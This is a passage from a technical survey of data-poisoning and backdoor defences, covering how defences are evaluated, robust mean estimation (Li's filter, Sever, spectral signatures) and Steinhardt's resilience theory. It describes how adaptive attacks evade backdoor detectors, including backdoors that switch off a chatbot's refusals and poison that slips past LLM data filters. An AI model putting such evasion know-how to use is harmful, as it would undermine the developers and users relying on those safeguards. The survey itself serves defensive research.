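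Koh and colleagues did not establish why this happens, but guessed that the text datasets suffered from having more features and less clearly separated classes. Suya and colleagues confirmed that separation matters. They worked out the best possible attack on a simple model with normally distributed classes, then derived limits on attacks for more general data. Poisoning does little harm when the classes are far apart and tightly packed, because the boundary can then move some way without crossing many examples. It also does less harm when the set of permissible poisoned examples is small, because none of them can shift the boundary much. A filter helps by shrinking that set. The error rate on clean data does not reliably predict vulnerability. The Enron data were still highly vulnerable after the researchers removed the 3% of emails nearest the boundary.

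Even a filter that did nothing would have looked effective on MNIST-1-7. To measure a filter's effect, an evaluator has to run the same attack without it and include datasets on which that attack does substantial damage.

### What a passed test shows

The most harm done by any tested attack is a lower bound on the worst case, whereas a guarantee is an upper bound. The Enron results prove that 3% poison can push the error to nearly 24% against any of the five filters. The earlier tests, in which the error stayed near 10%, did not rule out a more harmful attack.

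A defence may pass a test because it works, because the dataset is hard to poison, or because the attacker searched badly. Even so, the result is useful evidence about attackers who behave like the ones in the test. A spammer who copies a published attack without adapting it will probably do about as badly as the researchers did, but the result is much weaker evidence about someone who studies the filter first.

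A defence can stop a known test-time attack without removing the inputs that fool the model. Many of these attacks follow the gradient, which shows what small change to an input would raise the model's error fastest. If a defence makes the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness, the attack fails to find those inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed security against an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a certificate. Seven relied on this effect, and the paper developed techniques for getting around each form of it.

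Researchers then began to check new defences against a list of five common symptoms of obfuscated gradients, and took the robustness to be real if they found none. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the symptoms don't cover every case, so passing the checklist is not conclusive. Like the attacks it was meant to supplement, the checklist could reveal only known types of failure.

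### What a good test requires

The most important requirement is that tests include an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, of which only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

The review found other gaps. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The newest of the five most popular test attacks dated from 2021. Fewer than half of the papers reported accuracy on clean inputs, even though a defence can stop any backdoor by making the model useless on all inputs. Few reported the defence's running time or its effect on a model with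 no backdoor.

Abad and colleagues also retested 16 representative defences against five attacks, which took more than 170 days of computing. Several defences that did well on MNIST failed on ImageNet, where they either left the backdoor working or reduced accuracy almost to zero. The exception was the method from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which held the attacks to a success rate of 1% or less on ImageNet and kept accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, which has smaller images and fewer classes, it stopped one subtle attack only by cutting accuracy below 10%. A ranking of defences on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on another.

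Easy tests are still necessary even when harder ones are available. One defence in the comparison failed in 93.8% of cases against BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks. The reviewers recommend testing against a mix of old and new attacks, with different types of model and datasets of varying difficulty, and reporting the resources the defence requires and its effect on clean models. They consider an adaptive attack crucial but not sufficient by itself.

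Averages can also mislead when the attacker wants to change one particular prediction. Evaluators usually pick target inputs at random and report how often the attack succeeds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that some inputs are much easier to poison than others. An attack that works on 10 of 100 random targets has a 10% success rate, which hides how vulnerable those ten are. The team developed measures that use only a cleanly trained model to predict which inputs are most vulnerable, so that a defender can protect them first. They recommend judging an attack's strength by testing it on the inputs that are hardest to poison.

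### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Many backdoor detectors assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the trained model. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that this held for a range of existing attacks, then built attacks for which it did not. Later work has tried to repair such detectors. *TED-LaST* (2025) shows that adaptive attacks, including some stronger ones of its own, defeat leading detectors, and presents an improved detector. Against all these attacks, more than 90% of the inputs the new detector flags are malicious, and its F1 score, which also accounts for the malicious inputs it misses, is above 85%. A detector could meet both minimums and still miss about a quarter of the malicious inputs.

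Other developers report that an adaptive attack weakened their defence without defeating it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) presents a defence for text-summarising models, with one check on the training examples and another on the finished model. When the attacker spread the poison to avoid standing out, the first check found 73.8% of it instead of 90.4%. The second check still identified every poisoned model, but their average score was 8.1, only slightly above the threshold of 7.5. This attack targeted the first check, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who tries to evade both at once.

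*DEFUSE* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for image models and measures it by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random malicious input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An adaptive attack lowered the AUROC to 0.78, and adding random noise to the attacked images raised it to 0.90. The attack did not account for this noise, so one that did would be a better test of the repair.

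The lowest score comes from *Probe before You Talk* (2025), a defence against backdoors that switch off a chatbot's refusals. The defender combines a user's input with a harmful request, called a probe, and checks how the model responds. When an attacker knew the exact probe, the AUROC fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The developers consider this attacker unrealistic because the defender can choose from an effectively unlimited number of probes and keep the choice secret. Relying on a secret is reasonable when it is as easy to change as a password, but the argument would be more convincing with a test in which the attacker knows how the defender picks probes without knowing which one is in use.

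New attacks also still get past older defences. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that poisons malware detectors with working programs that closely resemble normal training samples. In one setting, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time without a defence, and neither standard filters nor an ensemble of models trained on five separate parts of the data consistently stopped it. In the ensemble's best reported case, the attack still succeeded 77% of the time against one detector.

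*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in training data for language models. Two types of filter caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset but no more than 6% of those in a new attack, so passing the standard test did not predict success against the new attack. The attack survived all eleven data-level defences tested, including some that were given a full description of it. The main experiments poisoned every training example, compared with 3% in the Enron tests, so the results do not show that a small amount of the same poison would do equal harm.

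These evaluations don't give a failure rate for empirical defences, because researchers choose which attacks to try. The developers of a defence usually design the adaptive attacks against it. They know its weak points better than anyone, but they also have a reason to stop testing once the results look good.

### Defences that need trusted data

A defender who has some examples known to be clean can compare the rest with them. Nelson and colleagues, who also devised the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, proposed an early method called Reject on Negative Impact. It trains one model on the trusted examples alone and another with a single untrusted example added, and it rejects the untrusted example if the two models differ too much. Later methods use trusted data to detect poisoned examples, or to recognise or repair backdoored models.

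Koh and colleagues noted that trusted data can be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender who has plenty could train on them alone. Methods that need trusted data are therefore useful only if a small set is enough, which was an open question in 2018. According to Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, some methods assume 100 verified examples and several assume 1,000. One uses 20% of the training data by default, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

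The second difficulty is that poison may get into the trusted set itself. Zeng and colleagues measured what happens to five defences when it does:

| Defence and measure | Size of trusted set | Result with a clean set | Poisoned examples added to the set | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images caught | 100 | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD: AUROC for spotting backdoored models | 1,000 | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% |
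| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 1,000 | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repair | 1,000 | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training on wrong labels | 100 | 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image among 100 made the frequency detector useless. Human inspectors noticed most examples with wrong labels, but they did little better than chance when an attacker had changed only the images and left the labels correct. Zeng and colleagues developed Meta-Sift, which looks for a small subset of the data that is certain to be clean instead of trying to find all the poison. In their tests, the subsets it chose contained no poison under a wide range of attacks. This result is again empirical, so any remaining uncertainty about the subset carries over to the defences that rely on it.

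Han and colleagues need far fewer verified examples because they also use known poison. In their standard setting, the defender has 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. A separate model, trained on other pictures, measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22, and the defender discards those that resemble the poisoned images more than the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the method found an average of at least 480 of them in every test without a trigger. It discarded fewer than 1,000 images in total and held attack success to at most 5%. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

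The method assumes that new poison will look like the poison already found, an assumption Koh and colleagues had warned about. Han and colleagues expect that an adaptive attacker would struggle to imitate the clean examples or avoid resembling the poisoned ones, because the attacker doesn't know which images the defender has verified. But an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike without knowing the verified set. Each image might then have less effect, but two known examples would no longer be a good guide to the other 498. Han and colleagues have not yet tested any of these attacks.

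## Li (2018): efficient robust estimation in high dimensions

Li's thesis assumes that the clean data come from a distribution without too many extreme values, instead of relying on trusted examples or samples of known poison. Under that assumption, Li proves limits on how far any poison within the budget can push an estimate, and these limits don't grow with the number of features.

The basic task is simpler than training a spam filter. The statistician has to estimate the mean or covariance of an unknown distribution from n points, each a list of d numbers, after the strongest of Li's adversaries has corrupted a fraction ε of them. The covariance records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Many learning algorithms depend on averages, so a robust way to calculate them is a natural place to start.

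### Accuracy, speed and sample size

Li judges an estimator by its error, its running time and the number of samples it needs. Some error is unavoidable however much data there is, but it should depend on ε, not d. The running time should grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, and preferably slowly enough for large datasets.

Earlier work had failed on the second criterion. In a 1997 retrospective that Li quotes, Huber complained that designing an algorithm to prove that it tolerates a lot of corruption was very different from designing a practical version. He wanted methods that could handle regression "with a 2000 by 50 matrix or so", meaning 2,000 observations of 50 features, and thought this would rule out every recent proposal. Genetic data often have tens or hundreds of thousands of features.

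### How small errors add up

The median works well when there is a single feature. If 1% of the points are bad and all lie far to the right, the median moves from the 50th percentile of the clean data to about the 50.5th. For normally distributed data, this is a shift of 0.013 standard deviations, no matter how far out the bad points are.

The obvious extension is to take the median of each feature separately. But an attacker can put the bad points far out in every feature at once, so that every median is wrong by about 0.013. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between the estimate and the true mean is the square root of the sum of the squared errors:

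√(d × (error in each feature)²) = √d × (error in each feature)

The error in each feature is proportional to ε, so the total error across d features is proportional to ε√d. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, ε√d is 1, and the total error is about 1.3 standard deviations. Each feature is only slightly off, but a classifier that adds up 10,000 features can add up their errors too.

Removing distant points is no better, as the failure of the L2 filter showed. With 10,000 features, typical clean points lie about 100 units from the mean, so bad points that make up 1% of the data can sit that far out in one direction and move the average by 1. The University of Washington course notes *Lecture 3* (2025) derive a general error of about ε√d, where ε is the fraction of bad points and d is the number of features. Li argues that no method that judges points one at a time can do better.

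Statisticians already knew of estimators that avoid this problem. One is the Tukey median, the most central point of the data as measured by depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any flat boundary through it leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. For normally distributed data its error is proportional to ε in any number of dimensions, but computing it is NP-hard. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes another accurate method, which combines one-dimensional estimates from a number of directions that grows exponentially with d. This is infeasible for 10,000 features, since 2^10,000 has 3,011 digits.

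### Why a shifted mean leaves a trace

The efficient algorithms rely on a link between the mean and the variance. Suppose that the bad points move the average by δ in some direction. They are only a fraction ε of the data, so on average they must lie about δ/ε from the true mean in that direction. Variance is an average of squared distances, so they add at least about

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. To move the average by 1 with 1% of the data, the bad points must lie an average of 100 units out, and they add about 100 to a variance that should be 1.

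Spreading the poison out makes it harder to notice but also reduces the damage. Suppose the bad points are split evenly among 100 perpendicular directions, still 100 units from the mean. The average then moves by only 0.1, though the variance in each of those directions still doubles from 1 to about 2. If the bad points lie in random directions, their effects largely cancel out. The statistician can leave such points in the data and only needs to deal with those that shift the average in the same direction.

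Diakonikolas and Kane turn this argument into a check on the data. They call a clean dataset stable if deleting any fraction ε of its points only slightly changes its mean and variance in every direction. Let s be the largest distance between the dataset's mean after such a deletion and the true mean. If the corrupted data have a variance of at most 1 + λ in every direction, their mean is within a constant times (s + √(ελ)) of the true mean. The defender can calculate λ from the corrupted data but has to assume a value for s, because s depends on the clean data.

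A small shift can still escape detection. Suppose the clean data are normally distributed and the attacker removes the most extreme 1% of values along one direction, which lowers the variance in that direction by about 0.08. The attacker can then put those points back on one side, about 2.9 standard deviations from the average. This restores the variance to 1 but moves the average by 0.03. A test of the variance would not detect the change, so the method cannot guarantee an error much smaller than 0.03.

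### The filter, step by step

Li's more practical algorithm, called filtering, repeatedly looks for this trace and removes the points that cause it:

1. Calculate the average and covariance of the remaining points, and find the direction in which the points vary most.
2. Compare the variance in that direction with the most that clean data could plausibly produce. If it is not much larger, stop and return the average.
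3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along that direction, ignoring all other directions.
4. Find a distance beyond which there are more points than the clean distribution would allow. Delete those points and return to step 1.

In the example with 10,000 features, the bad points are no further from the mean than typical clean points, so total distance doesn't distinguish them. Along the direction of greatest variance, however, they lie about 100 units from the mean, while almost every clean point is within 5, so the first round removes all the bad points.

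A careful attacker can make poisoned and clean points overlap, so the filter also deletes some clean points. Even so, for data with normal-like tails, each round provably either returns an accurate average or removes more poisoned points than clean ones, so the data become cleaner until the algorithm stops. The proven limit on the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to d, the number of features, but Li found that three or four rounds were often enough in practice. Each round is fast because the program can find the direction of greatest variance without writing out the full covariance matrix, which would have 100 million entries for 10,000 features.

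If the clean data may have heavier tails, the filter picks a cut-off uniformly at random between zero and the largest score, and deletes every point that scores above it. A point's score is its squared distance from the average along the chosen direction, and its chance of deletion is proportional to that score. When the variance is too large, the bad points account for at least half of the total score, so each round deletes, on average, at least as many bad points as good ones.

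The same approach works for the covariance, which is an average of products of pairs of features. The algorithm looks for signs of tampering in how those products vary. This takes far more memory, because 10,000 features have about 50 million distinct products. Li's experiments with covariance used at most 100 features.

### What the theorems guarantee

The guaranteed error depends on what the statistician can assume about the clean data. The table omits constant factors and uses natural logarithms.

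| Assumption about the clean data | Error in the mean | Value for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, with identity covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Variance of at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.1 |

Sub-Gaussian means that extreme values are no more common in any direction than in a normal distribution. Identity covariance means that the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A statistician who knows the true covariance can rescale the data to meet this condition. With 10,000 features, the error in the first row is then about 0.02, compared with 1 for the feature-by-feature median.

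The second assumption is weaker because it sets only an upper limit on the variance. The clean data might hardly vary in some directions, so an attacker could add nearly 1 to the variance there before it looked suspicious. Setting δ²/ε equal to 1 gives δ = √ε, or 0.1 in this example. Diakonikolas and Kane note that both this rate and the sub-Gaussian rate are the best possible up to a constant factor.

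For normally distributed data with an unknown mean and covariance, Li proves that an efficient algorithm can estimate the whole distribution. The estimated probability of any event is off by at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), and ε log(1/ε) is about 0.05 when ε = 0.01.

The main weakness of the result is the sample size it requires. For sub-Gaussian data, the theorem needs about d/ε² points, up to logarithmic factors, which is 100 million for 10,000 features and 1% corruption. Most of this requirement would remain even without corruption, because an ordinary average of clean data has an error of about √(d/n) and so takes 100 million points to reach an error of 0.01. But few people with 10,000 features have that much data. With 10,000 points, chance alone would make the sample variance of clean, normally distributed data about 4 in some direction, which would hide a much larger attack.

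### Weights and higher moments

The thesis also contains a method based on convex programming, which gives each point a weight and searches for weights that keep the variance small in every direction. The ideal weights would be zero for every bad point and equal for all the others, but the statistician doesn't know which points are bad. The direction of greatest variance still yields a test that the current weights fail and the ideal ones pass. Each test rules out part of the space of possible weights, and a standard optimisation method uses the tests to find good weights. As Diakonikolas and Kane explain, this works for any stable dataset but is slow, so filtering has been the usual choice in practice.

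Another method, called sum-of-squares, uses higher moments, which are averages of higher powers of the data. If the moments up to the t-th are no larger than those of a normal distribution, and there is a sufficiently simple proof of this, the error falls to a constant times ε^(1−1/t). For t = 4 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.03 instead of 0.1, ignoring the constant. However, the required sample size grows as d to a power proportional to t, so the method is impractical for thousands of features. Li also used sum-of-squares to separate mixed populations whose averages are much closer together than earlier efficient methods could handle.

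### From the theorems to working programs

Li tested the filter on artificial data with 100 to 400 features and 10% noise. Its error was almost as low as that of averaging only the clean points, while the errors of simpler methods, such as removing distant points, grew with the number of features. This suggests that the unknown constants in the theorem are small. The test is weaker evidence of how the filter would perform against attackers, because the noise came from a few fixed distributions and nobody optimised it against the filter.

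A second experiment used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Plotting the data's two main directions of variation produces something close to a map of Europe, and a small amount of added noise ruins it. The filter recovered most of the map from a version of the data with 20 features. It also deleted the data of some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, and Li thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. This is a drawback of the approach. The theorem protects the average of the clean data, and removing a small group can leave that average almost unchanged.

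The programs also differ from the algorithms in the proofs. Random deletion was unstable and could remove almost all the data, so Li replaced it with a rule that deletes a fixed share of the highest-scoring points. Some versions stopped after a fixed number of rounds instead of checking the variance, and others adjusted the cut-off until they had deleted about the expected number of points. These changes improved the results, but the theorems don't cover them.

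### Sever: filtering by gradients

Protecting a classifier takes a further step beyond protecting an average. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), which Li and Steinhardt co-wrote and which is also a chapter of the thesis, applies the filter to gradients. An example's gradient shows which small change to the model's parameters would most increase the loss on that example. Training normally ends when the gradients of all the examples average to about zero.

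If poison pulls the model far from where the clean data would have put it, the clean gradients no longer average to zero, so the poisoned ones must be cancelling them. Since few examples are poisoned, their gradients must be large and point in much the same direction. This is the same pattern as in mean estimation. Sever trains a model, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, deletes examples with extreme gradients in that direction, and trains again.

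The theorem assumes that, for every allowed setting of the parameters, the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and an average close to the population's. With probability at least 90%, Sever returns a model whose average gradient over the clean population is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus a small allowance for imperfect training. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this bound. The proof shows that, in a successful run, Sever deletes at most a fraction 11ε of the data, or 11% when ε is 1%.

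A small average gradient means that small changes to the parameters can't improve the model much. When the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, the model's average loss must also be close to the best possible. This covers support vector machines and common kinds of regression. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem doesn't rule out Sever returning one much worse than the best. Even in the convex case, the theorem limits only the average loss, so it gives little protection against a targeted attack.

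The first experiment used the Enron emails and a support vector machine. With 1% poison, the worst attack raised Sever's test error from 3% to 7.3%, while the other defences' worst errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. One of those defences also used gradients but measured their total distance from the average instead of their distance along one direction.

With 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.5%. The cause was 6 of the 48 attacks, in which some poisoned emails had a gradient of zero because the model classified them correctly. Their gradients became detectable only after Sever had deleted other poison and the retrained model began to misclassify them. A third round of deletion reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks. The researchers added that round after seeing the attacks succeed, so the repaired version has been shown to work only against known attacks.

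The experiments don't show what the theorem guarantees for Enron. Sever as tested deleted a fixed share of the emails for a fixed number of rounds, whereas the proof requires random deletion and a test for when to stop. The training set was also small, at 4,137 emails. Li proves that the conditions hold for this type of classifier with about d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With Enron's 5,116 features and 1% poison, that is more than 500,000 emails. The theorem might hold with fewer, but nobody has proved that it covers this case.

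The second experiment predicted the activity of potential drugs from 410 features. With 10% poison, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.23 on the original data and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the other defences. With enough poison, most of those defences did worse than no defence, because they mainly deleted good data and so increased the influence of the poison. Sever's error stayed fairly small even when the attack settings were chosen specifically to hurt it. With very little poison, every method beat the model trained on the original data, apparently because the defences removed a few natural outliers from that data.

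For the emails, the researchers tried many settings of an existing attack and reported the ones that hurt Sever most. This is a harder test than a single standard attack, but an attacker who tried to imitate clean gradients might do better. Sever is the robust algorithm that Koh and colleagues suggested attacking. Li also points out that real data often vary a great deal in a few directions even without poison, which makes σ large and the guarantee correspondingly weak.

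### Backdoors in neural networks

The thesis also applies the filter to backdoors, but without a theorem. Brandon Tran, Li and Aleksander Mądry published this work as *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. The attacker took pictures from one class, added a small mark as the trigger, sometimes a single coloured pixel, and labelled them as another class. As few as 250 such pictures could make the model misclassify more than 90% of test pictures with the mark, while hardly changing its accuracy on normal pictures.

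The defender trains a network on the poisoned data and records each picture's representation, a list of numbers calculated by one of the network's later layers. For each class, the defender finds the direction in which the representations vary most, deletes the most extreme pictures along it, and retrains the network. Filtering the raw pixels doesn't work, because a small mark changes a picture far less than normal pictures differ from one another.

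According to Li, the network learns to amplify the mark because it is a very reliable clue to the false label. In one test with marked planes labelled as birds, the length of the average representation of the "bird" class barely changed, from 78.8 to 78.9. But the largest singular value, which measures spread along the main direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613.

The filter worked well against these attacks, in many cases removing every poisoned picture. The retrained network then misclassified marked pictures about as rarely as a network trained on clean data. The defence could still work when the filter missed some poisoned pictures. In one attack on the "bird" class, 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures survived, but they were too few to maintain the backdoor. After retraining, the network misclassified 2.0% of the marked test pictures, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

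Li says that the explanation is heuristic and that the defence has no rigorous guarantee. The mean-estimation theorem assumes that the clean points come from a well-behaved distribution, but here the points are representations from a network trained partly on poison, and there is no proof that the poison must stand out in them. The defender must also estimate the poisoning budget, because the method deletes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned pictures from each class. Later attacks that kept poisoned and clean examples close together inside the network often got past the defence. It found no poisoned pictures for most of the class pairs tested in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019).

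### Work since 2018

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the backdoor defence for models that process computer code. The paper's tests show why these models need a defence, since every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

The theory has become simpler and more general. By 2019, Diakonikolas and Kane could derive many of the results from the single idea of a stable dataset. They also showed that data with identity covariance and a bounded k-th moment allow an error proportional to ε^(1−1/k) without the slower sum-of-squares method, which has the same rate. However, the statistician must know the covariance.

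The 2025 and 2026 results on mean-shift contamination achieve lower error rates than these, but only because the attacker's bad points in that setting carry random noise. They don't improve the guarantees against Li's adversary.

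## Steinhardt (2018): when learning from corrupted data is possible

Each of Li's guarantees depends on an assumption about the clean data, and some assumption is unavoidable. Suppose 99% of the values in a dataset are near 0 and 1% are near a million. The large values may be poison, or they may be genuine, in which case the true average is about 10,000. A defender who knows nothing else about the clean data can't tell which. At the other extreme, a defender who knew that all the clean values were identical could take the most common one. In his thesis, Steinhardt looks for a condition between these extremes that is fairly weak but still makes robust learning possible, and calls it resilience.

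### Averages that survive deletions

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) introduces the idea with a game. Alice, the attacker, receives a set of clean points and adds poisoned points until they make up a fraction ε of the total. Bob must estimate the average of the clean points from the mixture. Alice knows which method Bob will use.

A set of points is (σ, ε)-resilient if deleting a fraction ε of it, or less, never moves its average by more than σ. In symbols, a set S with average μ is resilient if

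‖mean(T) − μ‖ ≤ σ for every subset T of S with at least (1−ε)|S| points

The double bars denote distance, |S| is the number of points in S, and σ is a distance, not a standard deviation. Resilience limits changes only in the average, while the stability condition that Diakonikolas and Kane use to analyse filters also limits changes in the variance.

The nine numbers 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 have an average of 10. Deleting the 8 raises the average to 10.25, deleting the 12 lowers it to 9.75, and deleting any other number changes it less. The set is therefore resilient to the loss of one point in nine, with σ = 0.25.

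### Why resilience is enough

Bob's strategy is to look for any set of (1−ε)n points, out of the n he received, that is at least as resilient as the clean set, and to return its average. Call the clean set S and the set he finds S′. The proof that this works takes four steps:

1. S and S′ each leave out εn of the points, so they have at least (1−2ε)n points in common.
2. The common points are what remains of S after deleting at most εn points, which is a fraction ε/(1−ε) of S. If S is resilient to that many deletions, the average of the common points is within σ of the average of S.
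3. S′ has the same size and is at least as resilient, so the average of the common points is also within σ of the average of S′.
4. The averages of S and S′ are therefore at most 2σ apart.

Bob doesn't have to know σ, because he can choose the most resilient set of the right size. He also doesn't have to identify the poison. S′ may contain all of it, but only if the poison does little harm there.

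Suppose Alice adds the number 100 to the nine above. The ordinary average jumps to 19. Any set of nine that includes the 100 fails the test, because deleting it would move the average by about 10, so Bob returns the correct answer. Alice does more damage by adding 12.5. Bob may then choose the set that leaves out the 8, which has an average of 10.5 and is exactly as resilient as the clean set. His error is 0.5, the most the proof allows. The ordinary average would have been closer, at 10.25, but it gives no protection if Alice adds 100 instead.

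Alice can only add points in this game, whereas Li's strongest adversary can also replace clean ones. The University of Washington course notes adapt the argument to that adversary by requiring the original data to be resilient to about twice as many deletions.

### Which data are resilient

Data are resilient when their tails are thin in every direction. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that a distribution is (σ, ε)-resilient exactly when, in every direction, the most extreme fraction ε of its values lie on average no more than σ(1−ε)/ε from the mean. For normal data, deleting the top 3% of values moves the mean by about 0.07 standard deviations. If 3% of a large dataset is poison and the rest is normally distributed with independent features, Bob's error is at most about 0.14 standard deviations, no matter how many features there are.

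When the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1, the possible error is larger. *Lecture 15* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), notes on a lecture by Sam Hopkins at MIT, shows why with a simple case. With ε = 1%, suppose that 99% of the observed values are 0 and 1% are 10. The clean values may all have been 0, with an attacker changing 1% of them, or the data may be genuine, with a variance just under 1. The true mean could therefore be 0 or 0.1, so no method can guarantee an error below 0.05. Deleting the values at 10 moves the average by 0.1, so the resilience bound here reflects a real ambiguity in the data, not a weakness of Bob's method.

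The same arithmetic applies to small groups of people. If 3% of a clean dataset consists of people whose values lie 10 units from everyone else's, deleting them moves the average by 0.3. The dataset can then be resilient only with σ of at least 0.3, which weakens Bob's guarantee to 0.6. He may leave out the whole group, much as Li's filter deleted the four people from Turkey.

Limits on higher moments strengthen the guarantee. If the k-th moments are bounded, σ is at most a constant times ε^(1−1/k), and with d features Bob can reach that error from about d^1.5/ε + d/ε² points. For 10,000 features and 1% poison, that is 200 million points, ignoring constants. Checking the moments directly would take about d^(k/2) points, or a trillion for k = 6. Steinhardt and colleagues thought their own figure was still too high and that the true requirement grows only slightly faster than d.

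Resilience also implies that a defender can estimate more accurately when poison arrives in batches. Suppose each contributor samples k answers to the same multiple-choice question from some population, and either all of a contributor's answers are corrupted or none are. Averaging each contributor's answers first groups the clean data more tightly. The error in the estimated frequencies is then √k times smaller than if the answers came one at a time, or five times smaller with 25 answers each. This is relevant when an attacker controls whole accounts.

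A limit on the number of altered points doesn't suit every kind of corruption. A faulty instrument, for example, may alter every reading, but only slightly. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) also considers limits on how far the data move, and shows that a generalised form of resilience makes robust estimation possible there too.

### From exhaustive search to efficient algorithms

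Bob's strategy proves that a good estimate exists, but it is impractical to compute. There are only ten sets of nine to check when one of ten points is bad, but about 2 × 10^57 sets of 970 when 3% of 1,000 points are poisoned. Checking even one set can be difficult in high dimensions, because the most damaging deletion may lie along any direction.

The thesis therefore turns to data with bounded moments and, according to its abstract, presents two classes of efficient algorithms, one based on moment estimation and the other on duality. Bounded variance is a natural starting point because it implies resilience. *Resilience* also proves a partial converse. If deleting any half of a set moves its average by at most σ, then at least half of the set has variance at most 288σ² in every direction. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, and the analogous claim for third moments is false.

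The algorithm in *Resilience* relies on the fact that clean points with small variance are all fairly well described by their own average. It works as follows:

1. Try to rebuild every point as a weighted average of many points in the dataset. Choose the weights so that the leftover errors are as small as possible in the direction where they are largest.
2. If the errors are larger than clean data would allow, reduce the influence of the points that were hardest to rebuild. Drop any point that has lost more than half of its influence, and return to step 1.
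3. Otherwise, return the average of the remaining points.

The clean points account for at most a quarter of the influence removed, so the algorithm can't discard too many of them. If the poisoned fraction ε is at most 25% and the clean variance is at most 1, the final error is at most a constant times √ε, the same rate as Li's filter achieves under this assumption. However, the constants in the proof are too large for a defender to use its numbers as a certificate. For example, one step shows that deleting a fraction ε of the surviving points moves their average by at most 40√ε, which is 4 standard deviations for ε = 1%. For clean data with a variance of 1, the true figure is about 0.1.

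*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses duality, a tool from optimisation, to find outliers in a wide range of learning problems. Every convex minimisation problem has a companion problem, called its dual, whose solution helps to show what is keeping the minimum high. The algorithm gives each training example its own copy of the model's parameters and fits all the copies at once, requiring them to lie within a small ellipse. A poisoned example can then affect the clean ones only by changing the ellipse's shape. If it changes the shape much, the dual solution identifies it, and the algorithm reduces its influence and starts again.

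### When most of the data is bad

An attacker who controls half the data can copy the clean set, shift the copy a long way and hand over both. The learner cannot tell which set is real, but it can still narrow the answer down to two. Charikar and colleagues study what they call list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate.

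If the clean fraction of the data, α, is 10%, Alice can add nine fake copies of the clean set, so Bob needs at least ten answers. *Resilience* proves that a list of at most 2/α answers is enough, which is 20 here. Bob keeps picking out non-overlapping resilient sets, each containing at least 5% of the data, until he can't find another. The clean points left over must then make up less than 5% of the data, or they would form another such set. So at least half of the clean points are in the sets he has picked, and at least one set contains enough of them for its average to be close to the true average.

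This search also takes exponential time, but Charikar and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for data with bounded variance. It returns a number of answers proportional to 1/α, one of which is within a constant times √(log(2/α)/α) standard deviations of the true mean. For α = 10%, the expression √(log(2/α)/α) is about 5.5. With 10,000 features, a single clean point typically lies about 100 standard deviations from the mean, so the untrusted data are very informative even when nine-tenths of them may be poison.

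A small amount of verified data can show which answer is right. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model and expect about log(m) verified points to be enough to choose among m answers. Sometimes one is enough. Suppose two candidate averages are 20 standard deviations apart. A verified point is about 100 standard deviations from the true average, so by itself it is a very poor estimate. But along the line joining the two candidates, it will almost always fall within 3 standard deviations of the right one, and so at least 17 from the other.

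A small trusted set can be enough for estimating an average, then, provided that the verified points are clean. With fewer verified points, a mistake in verifying one does more damage. If Bob relies on a single verified point and Alice supplied it, she controls his estimate.

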